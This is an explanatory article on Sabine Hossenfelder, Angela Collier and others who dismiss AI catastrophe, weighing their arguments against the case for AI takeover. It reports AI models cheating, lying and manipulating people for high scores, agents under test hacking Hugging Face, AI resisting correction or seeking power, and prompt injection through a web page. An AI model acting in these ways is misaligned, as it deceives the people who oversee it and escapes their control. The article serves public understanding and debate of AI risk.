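# Physicists and science commentators on YouTube who dismiss AI catastrophe

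## What is being disputed, and what counts as dismissing it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems wipe out humanity or permanently leave it without control of its own future. Many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies take this risk seriously. Some physicists and science commentators on YouTube have told large audiences that it is no reason for alarm. The two most prominent, Sabine Hossenfelder and Angela Collier, give different reasons. Hossenfelder expects superhuman AI soon but no runaway growth, while Collier says that AI does not exist but expects people to do harm with the technology that goes by that name.

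Much of the dispute depends on terms that people use loosely. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that can do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a person. A *superintelligence* would be far better than the best humans at nearly all such tasks. An *intelligence explosion* is very rapid growth in AI ability once AI systems do the research that improves AI. *Recursive self-improvement* refers to this loop of AI improving AI, whatever its speed.

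Journalists often conflate these ideas. In *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), the news site Common Dreams includes self-improvement in its definition of superintelligence, which excludes the view that superintelligence could arrive without self-improvement. The science writer Philip Ball has a more fundamental objection to the term AGI. He argues in Prospect (2026) that its advocates leave out empathy and emotional intelligence and keep the abilities that people can measure and sell, which makes the word "general" arbitrary. He may well be right about the word, but this does little to weaken the argument for catastrophe, since a system needs no empathy to break into computers or plan a campaign.

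### How engineers train a language model

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further on tasks and human ratings. A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers.

In the first stage, pre-training, a program cuts a very large body of text into short pieces called tokens and feeds them to the network. At each point the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program shifts all the network's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty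 smaller, then moves on to the next stretch of text. Over trillions of tokens the network learns grammar, then facts, then at least some of the reasoning that people have written down.

In the second stage, the network produces whole answers, which may be scored by human raters or by a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is right. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI credited that model to "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. It is a separate problem because nobody writes the system's aims in by hand. Engineers choose the text and the scoring, then test the system to find out how it behaves.

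### The argument for catastrophe

People who expect a catastrophe give many versions of the case, and most of them come down to these steps:

1. **AI systems become more able than people.** They overtake the best humans at research, programming, persuasion and planning. An intelligence explosion would make this sudden, but the step does not depend on one.
2. **Their goals are not reliably ours.** Training strengthens whatever scores well, which may differ from what the people doing the scoring wanted. "Goal" implies no feelings here: a chess program that steers towards checkmate has one.
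3. **They resist correction or gain power.** A system that people switch off or rewrite will not reach its goal, and money, computers and influence help with almost any goal. A good enough planner could work this out even if nobody had given it a drive to survive.
4. **People lose control and cannot get it back.** Systems that plan and hack better than people would also be better at keeping what they had taken.

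This differs from an ordinary disaster because the last step is permanent. In October 2023, an open letter warned that "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems" (The Next Web, 2023).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out such a case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and its defenders now point to evidence. Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback and led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, gave three lectures on the subject in November 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) lays out his reasons. He expects AI to speed up AI research within a year or two, followed by perhaps billions of agents that think faster than people and beat the best of them at almost everything. To support the claim about goals, he points to models that cheat, lie and manipulate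 people for high scores, and that sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when engineers penalise the cheating. He supports the claim about a bid for power with an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face, arguing that the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would.

That last comparison is the weak point of the argument. Step 3 needs agents that treat humans as obstacles to overcome and want to take over fully, and by Christiano's own account the agents did neither. The evidence about cheating bears much more directly on step 2.

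Believers also give very different odds. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50 per cent if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and lower if they take precautions. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, has said 10 to 20 per cent. These are judgements that no one can check against a record of past cases.

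Two common replies do not address the argument as it stands. One is to show a chatbot failing at something easy. Hubinger calls the risk from present models low and says he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, so a chatbot's failure weakens his argument only if it reveals a limit that later models will share. The other is to deny that machines are conscious, but none of the argument's four steps requires them to be. Believers are partly responsible for this confusion. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable share tied the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or something similar.

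### The two statements of 2023

Most of the public met this argument in the spring of 2023, through two short documents with famous names under them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the first in March. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of products already on sale. The institute's list of *FLI Open Letters* gives 31,810 signatures. The Decoder reported that the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models.

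Marcus's signature is one reason not to count all thirty thousand signatories as supporters of the extinction argument. The letter, which the trade site EMSNow reprinted as *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, raises propaganda and job losses as well as "loss of control of our civilization", and a person could have signed over any of these. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio gave his own reasons for signing, starting with machines that can pass for human in conversation and the political misuse of that power. He also called himself fundamentally optimistic about technology.

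The second document was more explicit. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed the *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), as did the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but the organisers noted in their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), that none from Meta had.

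Science channels had good reason to take up the subject. A presenter could read out the statement in ten seconds, and because the signatories attached no argument, probability or remedy, others had to explain it. Viewers who had heard a Turing Award winner and a chief executive speak of extinction wanted somebody outside the industry to tell them whether to believe it. On the day of release, the Los Angeles Times ran *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) and asked in the rest of the headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, had echoed the phrase about extinction before the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues recount.

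### Four claims that people call dismissal

Someone who dismisses the argument may be making any of four claims. They are easy to confuse because speakers often move between them within a few minutes. A person can hold any one of them without the others, provided that the claims about speed and harm are taken as conditional on somebody building the AI in question.

| Claim | What it denies | How a person can hold it and reject the other three |
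|---|---|---|
| It cannot be built | Step 1 | No machine will ever outthink us; one that did would improve fast and be deadly, and discussing it does no damage |
| It will not come fast | The urgency, none of the steps | Machines will overtake us gradually over a century and then turn on us, so the time to talk is now |
| It will not do harm of its own accord | Step 2 or step 3 | Superintelligence will arrive in a burst and do exactly as its owners tell it; open discussion is useful |
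| Talking about it does harm | None of the steps | The danger is real, near and the machines' own, but loud warnings make companies race harder |

A speaker can flatly deny step 1 and still be greatly alarmed about AI. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a cosmologist and particle physicist at the University of New Hampshire, wrote in a November 2026 post quoted by Common Dreams that "There is no risk superintelligence is coming". She went on to say that the danger comes from the "technofascists" who control the software. Collier isn't relaxed about the technology either.

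"It will not come fast" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that superhuman AI will arrive late or that it will improve slowly after it arrives. Hossenfelder's position makes sense only if these claims are kept separate, because she thinks superhuman AI will arrive soon but its growth will be limited. A sceptic who thinks AGI is fifty years away may still believe that it will improve explosively once it arrives.

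The computer scientist Andrew Ng expressed doubt about harm in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a week after the extinction statement. He listed bias, lost jobs and concentrated power as risks of AI but wrote that he could not see how it would lead to extinction. He did not claim that superhuman AI was impossible. He felt obliged to keep an open mind out of respect for Hinton and Bengio, and promised to talk to people who might explain the danger to him. "Dismissal" seems too strong a word for this, and fits better when a speaker offers one of the four claims as a settled reason to stop worrying about existential risk.

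The charge that talk of AI catastrophe is itself harmful comes mostly from people who study technology and society. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, whom Ball quotes, fears that rules written around "a future fantasy" would distract from the companies that hold power now. The linguist Emily Bender makes a similar complaint. Bareis and colleagues want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to how companies and states already embed AI in society, and they hold that nobody can prove or disprove the catastrophic futures. That is fair for the whole chain but less so for individual steps, since researchers can test whether models cheat or resist correction. Their sample stops in September 2024 and deliberately excludes books, blogs and commentaries, where they acknowledge most of this debate takes place.

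### The debate in late 2026

By late November 2026 the strongest models came from three companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of test scores, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 61, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI rates Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to its safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who make these systems sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He left after four months, before his shares vested, Mint reported in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), so self-interest is a poor explanation for his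 warning. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of a superintelligence, but he did not offer to slow Meta down. Governments have not followed these warnings with binding rules, least of all in Washington. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence, but President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Business Standard reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). He prefers an accord that he signed with company heads in September and calls morally binding. Under the accord, the companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent oversight committee to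 meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

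## Sabine Hossenfelder: superhuman AI soon, but no intelligence explosion

Sabine Hossenfelder is a German theoretical physicist who spent two decades in research before YouTube became her main occupation. She earned her doctorate in Frankfurt in 2003 with a thesis on microscopic black holes in theories with extra dimensions of space. She then held posts in Germany, the United States, Canada and Sweden, and published on quantum gravity, black holes and dark matter. During the COVID-19 pandemic she turned to explaining science on video. Her channel had a million subscribers by September 2023, when its income was helping to pay for her physics, and 1.79 million by September 2026. She is also known for her attacks on academic physics, which have drawn sharp criticism.

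Hossenfelder releases five videos a week, according to Hunter's (2025) interview for the science site FirstPrinciples, *Sabine Hossenfelder on AI, bad physics, and why science needs reform*, so her views on AI are scattered over many short pieces. Her fullest written argument is a magazine essay from June 2024, which deserves more weight than any summary of a video.

### The video against longtermism

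In 2022 Hossenfelder released a video against longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter a great deal morally, or more than anything else. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Longtermism gives people a reason to consider extinction worse than almost any other disaster, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later.

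The Effective Altruism Forum post *a critique of longtermism by popular youtube science channel* quotes her main criticisms. Longtermists, she said, "don't really care about famines or floods", because those will not wipe us out, and they accept a few million deaths "so long as we don't go extinct". She joked that anyone who puts away a bag of chips to have more children and populate the galaxy is a longtermist. She was bothered that so many of the movement's ideas came from a handful of philosophers in and around Oxford. She also quoted columnists who see longtermism as a belief system designed to suit rich people in technology and finance.

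She made a stronger point when she cited Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writing inspired much of effective altruism. Singer holds that how bad extinction would be depends on how much we value people who don't exist yet and may never exist. The loss could be trillions of lives if they count as much as living people, or about eight billion if they don't count at all. The forum poster disliked the video but accepted this as an important crux.

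She also brought up Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about very small probabilities. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think it is that he will pay, he can name a reward so large that the expected value, probability times payoff, favours handing over the wallet. Longtermist calculations can lead to the same kind of result. Suppose the future could hold 10²⁰ people and some project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. The expected gain is 10²⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁸ lives, so by expected value a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing ranks above one that is certain to save a million people from famine. The post presents the puzzle as unresolved.

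Effective altruists disagreed about how to answer her. The post's author replied that ranking one disaster above another means deciding where help does the most good, and that a few million deaths and a few billion are both unacceptable. One commenter called the video a political hit job, built from sound bites in old papers and from duties that no longtermist recognises, such as having as many babies as possible. But the same commenter noted that she spent her last minute praising the wish to protect the long-term future, provided that we also look after people alive today. Another doubted that she was being malicious and guessed that she had repeated what she read in the news.

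In the most candid reply, a commenter thought her line about famines and floods was roughly true of longtermists who simply maximise expected value. These longtermists do give such problems less attention and money. The commenter wrote that they should "just own that we care less" and explain why caring less is right.

Even if all her charges were fair, they would do little to weaken the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Longtermism raises the stakes of extinction but has no bearing on how likely AI is to cause it, and people don't need longtermism to object to a catastrophe that would kill everyone now alive. Pascal's mugging does not help her much either, because it concerns chances like one in a trillion, whereas Christiano, Hubinger and Hinton put the odds of a takeover or of extinction at 10 per cent or more. A critic can say that they made those numbers up, but that is a separate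 objection.

### Chatbots that understand a little

Hossenfelder discussed chatbots in a video of 11 March 2023. AlexDeM's *Sabine Hossenfelder* (2023), a post on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces her description of it. She wrote that she used to think AI systems "are actually pretty dumb" but had recently changed her mind and now believed they understood some of what they did, "if not very much". Without a reliable transcript, the details of the video come from TwinMind's *I believe chatbots understand part of what they say. Let me explain*, a machine-made summary, so their wording is not hers.

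She started from the Chinese Room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rulebook. He looks up the characters that come in, copies out the ones the book prescribes, and passes them back. People outside think he knows Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer that only follows rules does not understand anything either.

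Hossenfelder answered that understanding a thing means having a usable internal model of it, one that captures enough of its properties to answer questions about it. A child who has only memorised the multiplication table can recite 7 × 8 but can't work out 13 × 17, which requires understanding multiplication. Searle's rulebook resembles the memorised table. A neural network learns patterns and applies them to new questions, which she argued is what we mean by understanding. She conceded that nobody could tell a network from a large enough table by its answers alone, but she ruled out the table because people built and trained these networks and know what they are.

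She could have supported this with a count. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of twenty tokens. Even if only one in a billion makes sense as a question, there are more questions than atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰. No table could hold an answer to each, so a model that can answer arbitrary new questions has to work out its answers from something much smaller.

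She also compared the chatbot with a physicist. Physicists follow the equations and instructions of quantum mechanics to predict experiments correctly, though the equations do not translate into everyday words. If physicists nevertheless understand quantum mechanics, then following rules does not prove that a language model understands nothing. A viewer reported the same comparison in a forum thread, *Searle's "Chinese Room"*, so the machine summary is not the only source for it.

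Hossenfelder thought the models lacked contact with the physical world. ChatGPT gave her the correct latitudes of Windsor in England (51.5° N) and Toronto (43.7° N) but still placed Toronto further north, a mistake that someone picturing a globe wouldn't make. When AlexDeM repeated the test with London, ChatGPT again gave the right latitudes and the wrong conclusion, and it reversed itself several times before settling on the correct answer. She thought that a system that learns from text alone misses a good deal, because written language leaves out much of what people know.

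According to TwinMind's summary, she also predicted that big companies and governments would have the best AI, that the gap between rich and poor would widen, and that computers would eventually be conscious, because there is nothing magic about a human brain. The summary also has her saying that we might cause our own extinction by creating another intelligent species, and that this would serve us right. The last remark may well have been a joke, but if the summary is accurate, she did not regard extinction through AI as absurd in March 2023.

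### The reply to Aschenbrenner

Hossenfelder's fullest statement was *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, published in Nautilus on 20 June 2024. She was responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, which she had spent a weekend reading. OpenAI had recently fired Aschenbrenner, a researcher in his mid-twenties, and he had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. She remarked that it was perhaps not surprising that someone who makes money from AGI coming soon would argue that it will, but she thought his argument was worth considering.

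Aschenbrenner extrapolates from two trends that he thinks will not end soon. Companies keep building larger computing clusters, and researchers keep finding better algorithms. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing handicaps such as a lack of memory or the inability to use other software. He concludes that AI will surpass people at almost every task by 2027, then take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion.

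Hossenfelder accepts most of this. She agrees that AI will soon outsmart humans, mainly because she thinks human brains are slow and make constant mistakes. In her view, a machine that merely thought faster and avoided faulty conclusions would already change the world. She expects researchers to move beyond large language models, and adds her own prediction that symbolic reasoning, in which a program manipulates explicit statements by the rules of logic, will make a big difference. She also agrees that AI will soon afterwards do research on itself and improve its own algorithms. But she does not believe that an intelligence explosion will follow, because she thinks Aschenbrenner underestimates two limits, energy and data.

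On energy, Hossenfelder mostly repeats Aschenbrenner's own figures. He expects the most advanced models to run on 10 gigawatts by 2028, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars, and on 100 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost of a trillion. A typical power station delivers about one gigawatt, so the 2028 models would need about ten new power stations and the 2030 models about a hundred. Aschenbrenner calls even 100 gigawatts "surprisingly doable" with natural gas from about 1,200 new wells. Hossenfelder replies with a joke about falling back on nuclear fusion, which no power station yet uses, but offers no calculation to show that he is wrong.

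Her objection about data is stronger. Companies have already trained their models on much of what is available online, and the comparatively small amount that people add each day mostly keeps a model up to date. To improve, AI needs the knowledge that people have but don't write down, which philosophers call tacit knowledge, and information about the properties of physical objects that no video shows. She argues that better algorithms will not help, since "a computer can't learn from what isn't there".

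Aschenbrenner's answer is to send out robots to collect new data. AI would solve the remaining problems of robotics, and the first robots would build factories that make more robots. Hossenfelder asks where the materials for the factories would come from. Someone has to mine and transport them, and if robots do that too, the plan depends on the workforce it is meant to create. Making more of any advanced product also requires making more of all its components, which means moving things, approving plans and waiting for people, who are slow. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider. Hossenfelder expects the robot revolution to take "decades at best" and does not find it credible that anyone could build both a 100-gigawatt cluster and a robot workforce within six years.

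Opening mines and getting building permits is slow, which is a good reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's prediction that AI will transform the whole economy in a few years. But the intelligence explosion he also predicts could happen inside data centres that already exist.

The energy objection also has a gap, because a limit on energy does not by itself limit ability. A model's effective computing power is the amount of computing that goes into it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. A shortage of power stations limits the amount of computing, but Hossenfelder has already granted that AI will improve its own algorithms. If, for illustration, the amount of computing stayed fixed and algorithmic efficiency doubled every six months, effective computing power would still grow sixteenfold in two years.

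Hossenfelder's case against an intelligence explosion therefore depends mostly on the objection about data, which is meant to hold however good the algorithms become. The objection is convincing for a robot that has to learn how wet clay behaves, but less so for AI research, because much of that research consists of writing and running programs, and each run produces new data.

Her own hopes for AI are also hard to reconcile with this argument. She thinks AGI will almost certainly unlock huge progress in science because no human can read everything that scientists have published. It could find that a drug which failed against one disease might work against another, or that mathematicians in one field have already solved a problem that is still open in another. It might even settle whether dark matter is real. She writes that all this requires no new research. If so much remains to be discovered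 in the existing literature, the stock of data is a looser limit than she suggests. She could reply that these gains come only once and that growth slows down afterwards. That would be reasonable, but she would then have to say how large the gains are.

Her conclusion also weakens during the essay. She begins her objections by writing that she does not believe the explosion is going to happen, but in her last sentence she writes only that it "isn't as near as he thinks". Her reasons fit the second claim better, since the time it takes to build power stations and robots would delay an explosion but doesn't rule it out.

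### What she fears from superintelligence

Aschenbrenner devotes the second half of his essay to security, and here she largely agrees with him. Governments, she writes, dramatically underestimate how much power a superintelligence would give whoever has it. If they understood this, they would not let private companies develop one with almost no restrictions. Once they do understand, she predicts, they will try to get control of any AGI within reach and severely limit its use, though she stresses that she does not want this to happen. She jokes that anyone who wants to ask an AI how to overthrow the United States government will then need a security clearance.

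Hossenfelder calls alignment a serious problem but not the most urgent one. She thinks we should worry about people trying to rule the world with a superintelligent AI before we worry about the AI trying to rule it, but she gives no odds for either danger. She thereby concedes a good deal to the other side, because a system that could win the world for its owner would also be capable enough to be dangerous if its goals differed from the owner's. In Nautilus, she does not deny any of the four steps in the argument for catastrophe. She denies that the first will lead to a sudden leap, and is much more dismissive of an intelligence explosion than of the risk from AI.

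### The argument from failed predictions

The essay ends with a short history of mistaken predictions. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who won both a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award, speculated that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do. In the 1970s the cognitive scientist Marvin Minsky expected human-level machine intelligence within a few years. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted the technological singularity, an older name for the intelligence explosion, within thirty years. Hossenfelder concludes that people in frontier research vastly overestimate how fast anyone can change the world.

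The list does justify some distrust. Three very able people who knew the field predicted dates that were far too early, so neither ability nor closeness to the work makes a predicted date reliable. Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest, which is another reason for distrust.

If the failed predictions on this list are a reason to doubt experts who say "soon", they are equally a reason to doubt Hossenfelder's own claim that it won't be long until AI outsmarts us. Simon and Minsky predicted machines as able as people, which is the part of Aschenbrenner's forecast that she accepts, and only Vinge predicted an intelligence explosion.

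The causes of the failures don't match her theory either. Simon and Minsky were wrong because nobody knew how to make a machine do such things and the computers of their day were too weak, not because there were too few power stations. Their mistakes are evidence that human-level AI was harder to invent than it looked, but we can learn little from them about how quickly the world would change once it was invented.

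There is also a problem of selection, since she picked three forecasts that failed and did not count any that came true. But suppose that the record really were one of unbroken error. Bayes' rule gives the effect that a new forecast should then have on us:

odds after the forecast = odds before it × P(forecast | AGI is near) ÷ P(forecast | AGI is far off)

If experts are equally likely to announce that AGI is near whether or not it is, their forecasts don't change the odds. We can then ignore Aschenbrenner's confidence, but we still have to evaluate the trends he cites in computing power and algorithms. The experts' record would count as evidence against him only if they were less likely to announce AGI when it is near than when it is far off, and nothing in Hossenfelder's three examples suggests that. She can fairly say that insiders' enthusiasm proves nothing, but to argue that growth will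 be slow she has to rely on energy, data and the physical economy.

### The interview of July 2025

A year later Hossenfelder was talking mainly about what AI does to physics. She told Hunter it would bring huge changes, both good and bad. In the short term she feared for the journals, which already publish too many theory papers of little value. Physicists invent a particle nobody needs, adjust the parameters until the model more or less works, and submit the result. AI would make this easier, and original ideas would get lost. She thought things would have to get worse before they got better, and hoped the flood of papers would finally force physicists to reform.

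She had still found a good use for the technology. She gave a language model a confusing claim from a decades-old paper, and it answered that the claim was broken and suggested why. She looked it up, and the model was right. This is only one anecdote, but it is a small example of what she had predicted in 2024, that a machine would find things in the literature that people miss. She also described her own work on the idea that dark matter is a kind of superfluid, a fluid that flows without friction. The idea joins two areas of physics, and too few people know both well enough to make the connections. She said only that AI might help.

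Hossenfelder's best-known reservation is that AI systems are "not truly creative". She doesn't define creativity, and her own example makes the phrase hard to apply. If a model linked the physics of superfluids to that of dark matter in a way no physicist had thought of, many people would call that creative, even though all the ideas it combined had already been published.

Hunter writes, in his own words, that Hossenfelder "isn't an AI doomer", but he quotes nothing from her about extinction, alignment or an intelligence explosion. The interview is therefore poor evidence that she had come to see these dangers as smaller.

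### Three problems that she calls unsolvable

Later in 2025, she made a much stronger claim about the limits of AI in a video that discusses an OpenAI paper from that September. In her description of the video, reproduced on Video Highlight's page *Current AI Models have 3 Unfixable Problems*, she writes that three major problems blocking progress are "fundamentally unsolvable". She answers "I don't think so" to people who admit that today's models cannot reason like humans but, as they often do, add that the models will get there eventually. The rest of the page is a machine-made summary, and no reliable transcript has turned up, so what follows outlines her argument without quoting her.

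Hossenfelder first notes that engineers build language models to find patterns in words and image generators to find patterns in pictures. Neither is built for abstract thought, and she doubts that either will generalise well enough to be capable of it.

The second problem is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its input as an instruction when it should not. For example, a web page might include an instruction for any AI reading it to ignore its user. A language model receives its instructions and the material it must work on in the same stream of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Developers can mark the two more clearly or write better instructions, but Hossenfelder doesn't expect this to solve the problem completely.

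Her third problem is out-of-distribution generalisation, which means success on problems unlike those in the training data. She thinks current models interpolate well, filling gaps between examples they have seen, but fail when they have to go beyond those examples. She illustrates this with failed attempts to generate a video in which Jupiter uses a vacuum cleaner.

Hossenfelder seems to regard hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, as less hopeless. They arise when the right answer is rare or missing in the training data. The OpenAI paper proposes rewarding models for expressing uncertainty. Critics respond that users want answers and will not put up with being told constantly that the model doesn't know. Hossenfelder sees merit on both sides and thinks an occasional "I don't know" would reduce misinformation.

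She concludes from this that generative AI will stay useful for tasks such as translation but will not reach human-level intelligence, and that companies depending on it, such as OpenAI, may be in trouble. Human-level intelligence would need a new kind of network that reasons abstractly about many types of input without relying on language.

### Whether 2025 contradicts 2024

In June 2024 she said AI was about to outsmart us, and by late 2025 she said the leading kind of AI could not do it. The two statements are compatible, because in 2024 she already expected researchers to leave large language models behind and symbolic reasoning to be a large part of what came next. The abstract reasoning networks she spoke of in 2025 sound like the same idea under another name. The thinking behind it goes back at least to March 2023, when she said that language is only loosely tied to the world it describes.

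The word "soon" is harder to reconcile. In 2024 she agreed with Aschenbrenner's date, which he based on existing trends toward bigger clusters, better algorithms and fewer handicaps. If the systems that produced those trends can't reach human level, we can't use the trends to predict when some other system will. Somebody has to invent that system first, and it's hard to predict when, as her own examples of Simon and Minsky show. She may have other grounds for expecting the new networks within a few years, but the description and the summary of the video contain none. Her two claims don't contradict each other, but she should be less confident that superhuman AI is coming soon than she was in 2024.

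Her view of what a neural network can do has shifted further. In 2023 she took chatbots' ability to handle questions outside their training data as proof that they understand something. By late 2025 she was arguing that they will never think as we do because they can't get beyond that data. Both claims can be true if the new questions differ in kind. Multiplying two numbers that never appeared together in the training text is a small step from familiar sums, while a planet doing the housework is far from anything on film. The argument then depends on how large a step models can manage, and on whether that limit stays fixed as they improve. "Fundamentally unsolvable" implies that it does, but a list of present failures cannot establish a claim about all future versions of a technology.

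The change has mixed implications for existential risk. If language models are a dead end, superintelligence is probably further off than she thought in 2024, which leaves more time to prepare. But prompt injection makes her older worry more serious, because people could misuse a powerful system without owning it if a few lines of text in the right place were enough to redirect it.

There is no good evidence that she changed her position again in 2026. Her weekly email, *Sabine's Newsletter*, kept to general science. The headlines for 2 and 9 September range from hydrogen in Australia and warp drives to GPS trouble and "image hallucinations", and the 9 September issue carries another writer's name. No reliable text of a 2026 video in which she discusses an intelligence explosion or human extinction has been found. Her latest documented view of the technology therefore dates from late 2025,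 and her latest on alignment and people's abuse of AI is still in her June 2024 essay.

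## Angela Collier: AI does not exist, and people will do harm with it anyway

Angela Collier is a theoretical astrophysicist who makes YouTube videos as acollierastro. The notes to the podcast episode *How To Make Science Video's like Angela Collier* list AI among her channel's subjects, along with physics and science communication. Hossenfelder asks how far and how fast machines will advance, while Collier is more interested in what employers and banks will do with the machines they already have. She sums up her view in the title of her hour-long 2023 video, *AI does not exist but it will ruin everything anyway*.

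No reliable transcript of that video, or of any other she has made on AI, has turned up, so we know her argument from viewers' written accounts. The most careful account is by a critic, a working data scientist who writes the blog A Trivial Knot. His *Response to Dr. Collier on AI*, published on Freethought Blogs in July 2023, goes through the hour-long video point by point, with time stamps. An admirer retold one of her examples in the blog post *AI Doesn't Exist*.

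*For your consideration* (2024), a page of recommended videos on Old Dominion University's website, has five short sentences under Collier's video. They are probably her own description, since the texts under other videos on the page also read like their makers' descriptions. One sentence, "AI tools are helpful and cool as long as you know their limitations", is friendlier than the video's title. The others say that AI doesn't exist, that it has no "fidelity", that biased data give biased results, and that nobody should use it to make decisions.

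### The beaker and the raccoon

Collier acknowledges that AI is a research field. In the first seconds of the video she shows that AI contains machine learning, in which a program works out some of its own settings from data, and that machine learning contains deep learning, the branch that uses large neural networks. Viewers report that she also admitted early on that the subject was partly outside her own field. They understood her claim that AI does not exist to mean that no machine has the kind of comprehension people imagine when they hear the term.

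Her main illustration is a program that learns to recognise cats. Suppose its makers also want it to recognise cats in art, so they add pictures of stuffed toys and glass figurines, all labelled "cat". The program then labels a glass beaker a cat. It learned by adjusting its numbers until its labels matched those on the training pictures, without being given a definition of a cat. If most of the shiny, transparent things in those pictures were cats, shininess and transparency now count in favour of "cat". Collier presents this as a mistake that only a computer would make.

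The data scientist disagrees, because people also learn many words when somebody points at examples. Philosophers call this ostensive definition, and the pointing never settles which features matter. A toddler who calls a cow "doggie" has made the same mistake as in the beaker example. He concedes that machines learn less well than people do, but he blames this error on learning from examples, whether a person or a machine does it. He seems right. The beaker example is a good reason to distrust a program outside the conditions its makers tested, but it gives us little reason to think that the program works on principles wholly foreign to ours.

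Collier makes a similar point about chatbots with a school essay on Pocahontas. On the second page, the reader learns that Pocahontas could speak with trees and that her best friend was a talking, singing raccoon. Anybody can see that this is false without knowing anything about Pocahontas, but ChatGPT includes it anyway. The obvious source is Disney's 1995 cartoon. Collier's word "fidelity" covers both errors, but they would have different causes. The film does have a talking tree, so a model that mentions one has confused a cartoon with history. Nothing in pre-training marks a plot summary as less true than a historian's book. The raccoon never speaks in the film, so a model that gives it lines has made them up, which is hallucination in the strict sense.

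The admirer's explanation is wrong here, and it makes AI systems sound easier to control than they are. According to *AI Doesn't Exist*, ChatGPT built a huge database of references to Pocahontas, and an AI system can respond only in ways its programmers set out. A language model doesn't contain such a database, and its developers don't write its responses. If they did, they could align it through careful programming.

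Collier says this way of learning can also reproduce bias. Doctors learn to recognise skin diseases mostly from photographs of white patients and may misjudge the same diseases on darker skin. A program trained on those photographs will tend to make the same error. The data scientist agrees and adds that methods for correcting the bias exist but are difficult to apply, whether to people or to programs.

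### Harm that always passes through a person

Every harm that Collier predicts starts with somebody who trusts an AI system or hopes to save money with it. She expects firms to replace staff with AI, find that it does the work badly, and hire people back as contractors or on lower pay. A bank will refuse someone an account because its software has matched their name to that of a person who committed fraud before they were born. Somebody will ask a program for a song in the style of Prince, and other people will have to look at bad AI art.

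Collier sees the machine as a shoddy tool, with no aims that could differ from ours and no ability to carry out a plan. She therefore never reaches the second and third steps of the argument for catastrophe. Her claim that "AI does not exist" is about the present, while people like Hubinger worry mainly about systems that nobody has built yet. To refute their argument, she would have to show that no later system could plan well enough to be dangerous, or that such a system would do what its makers wanted.

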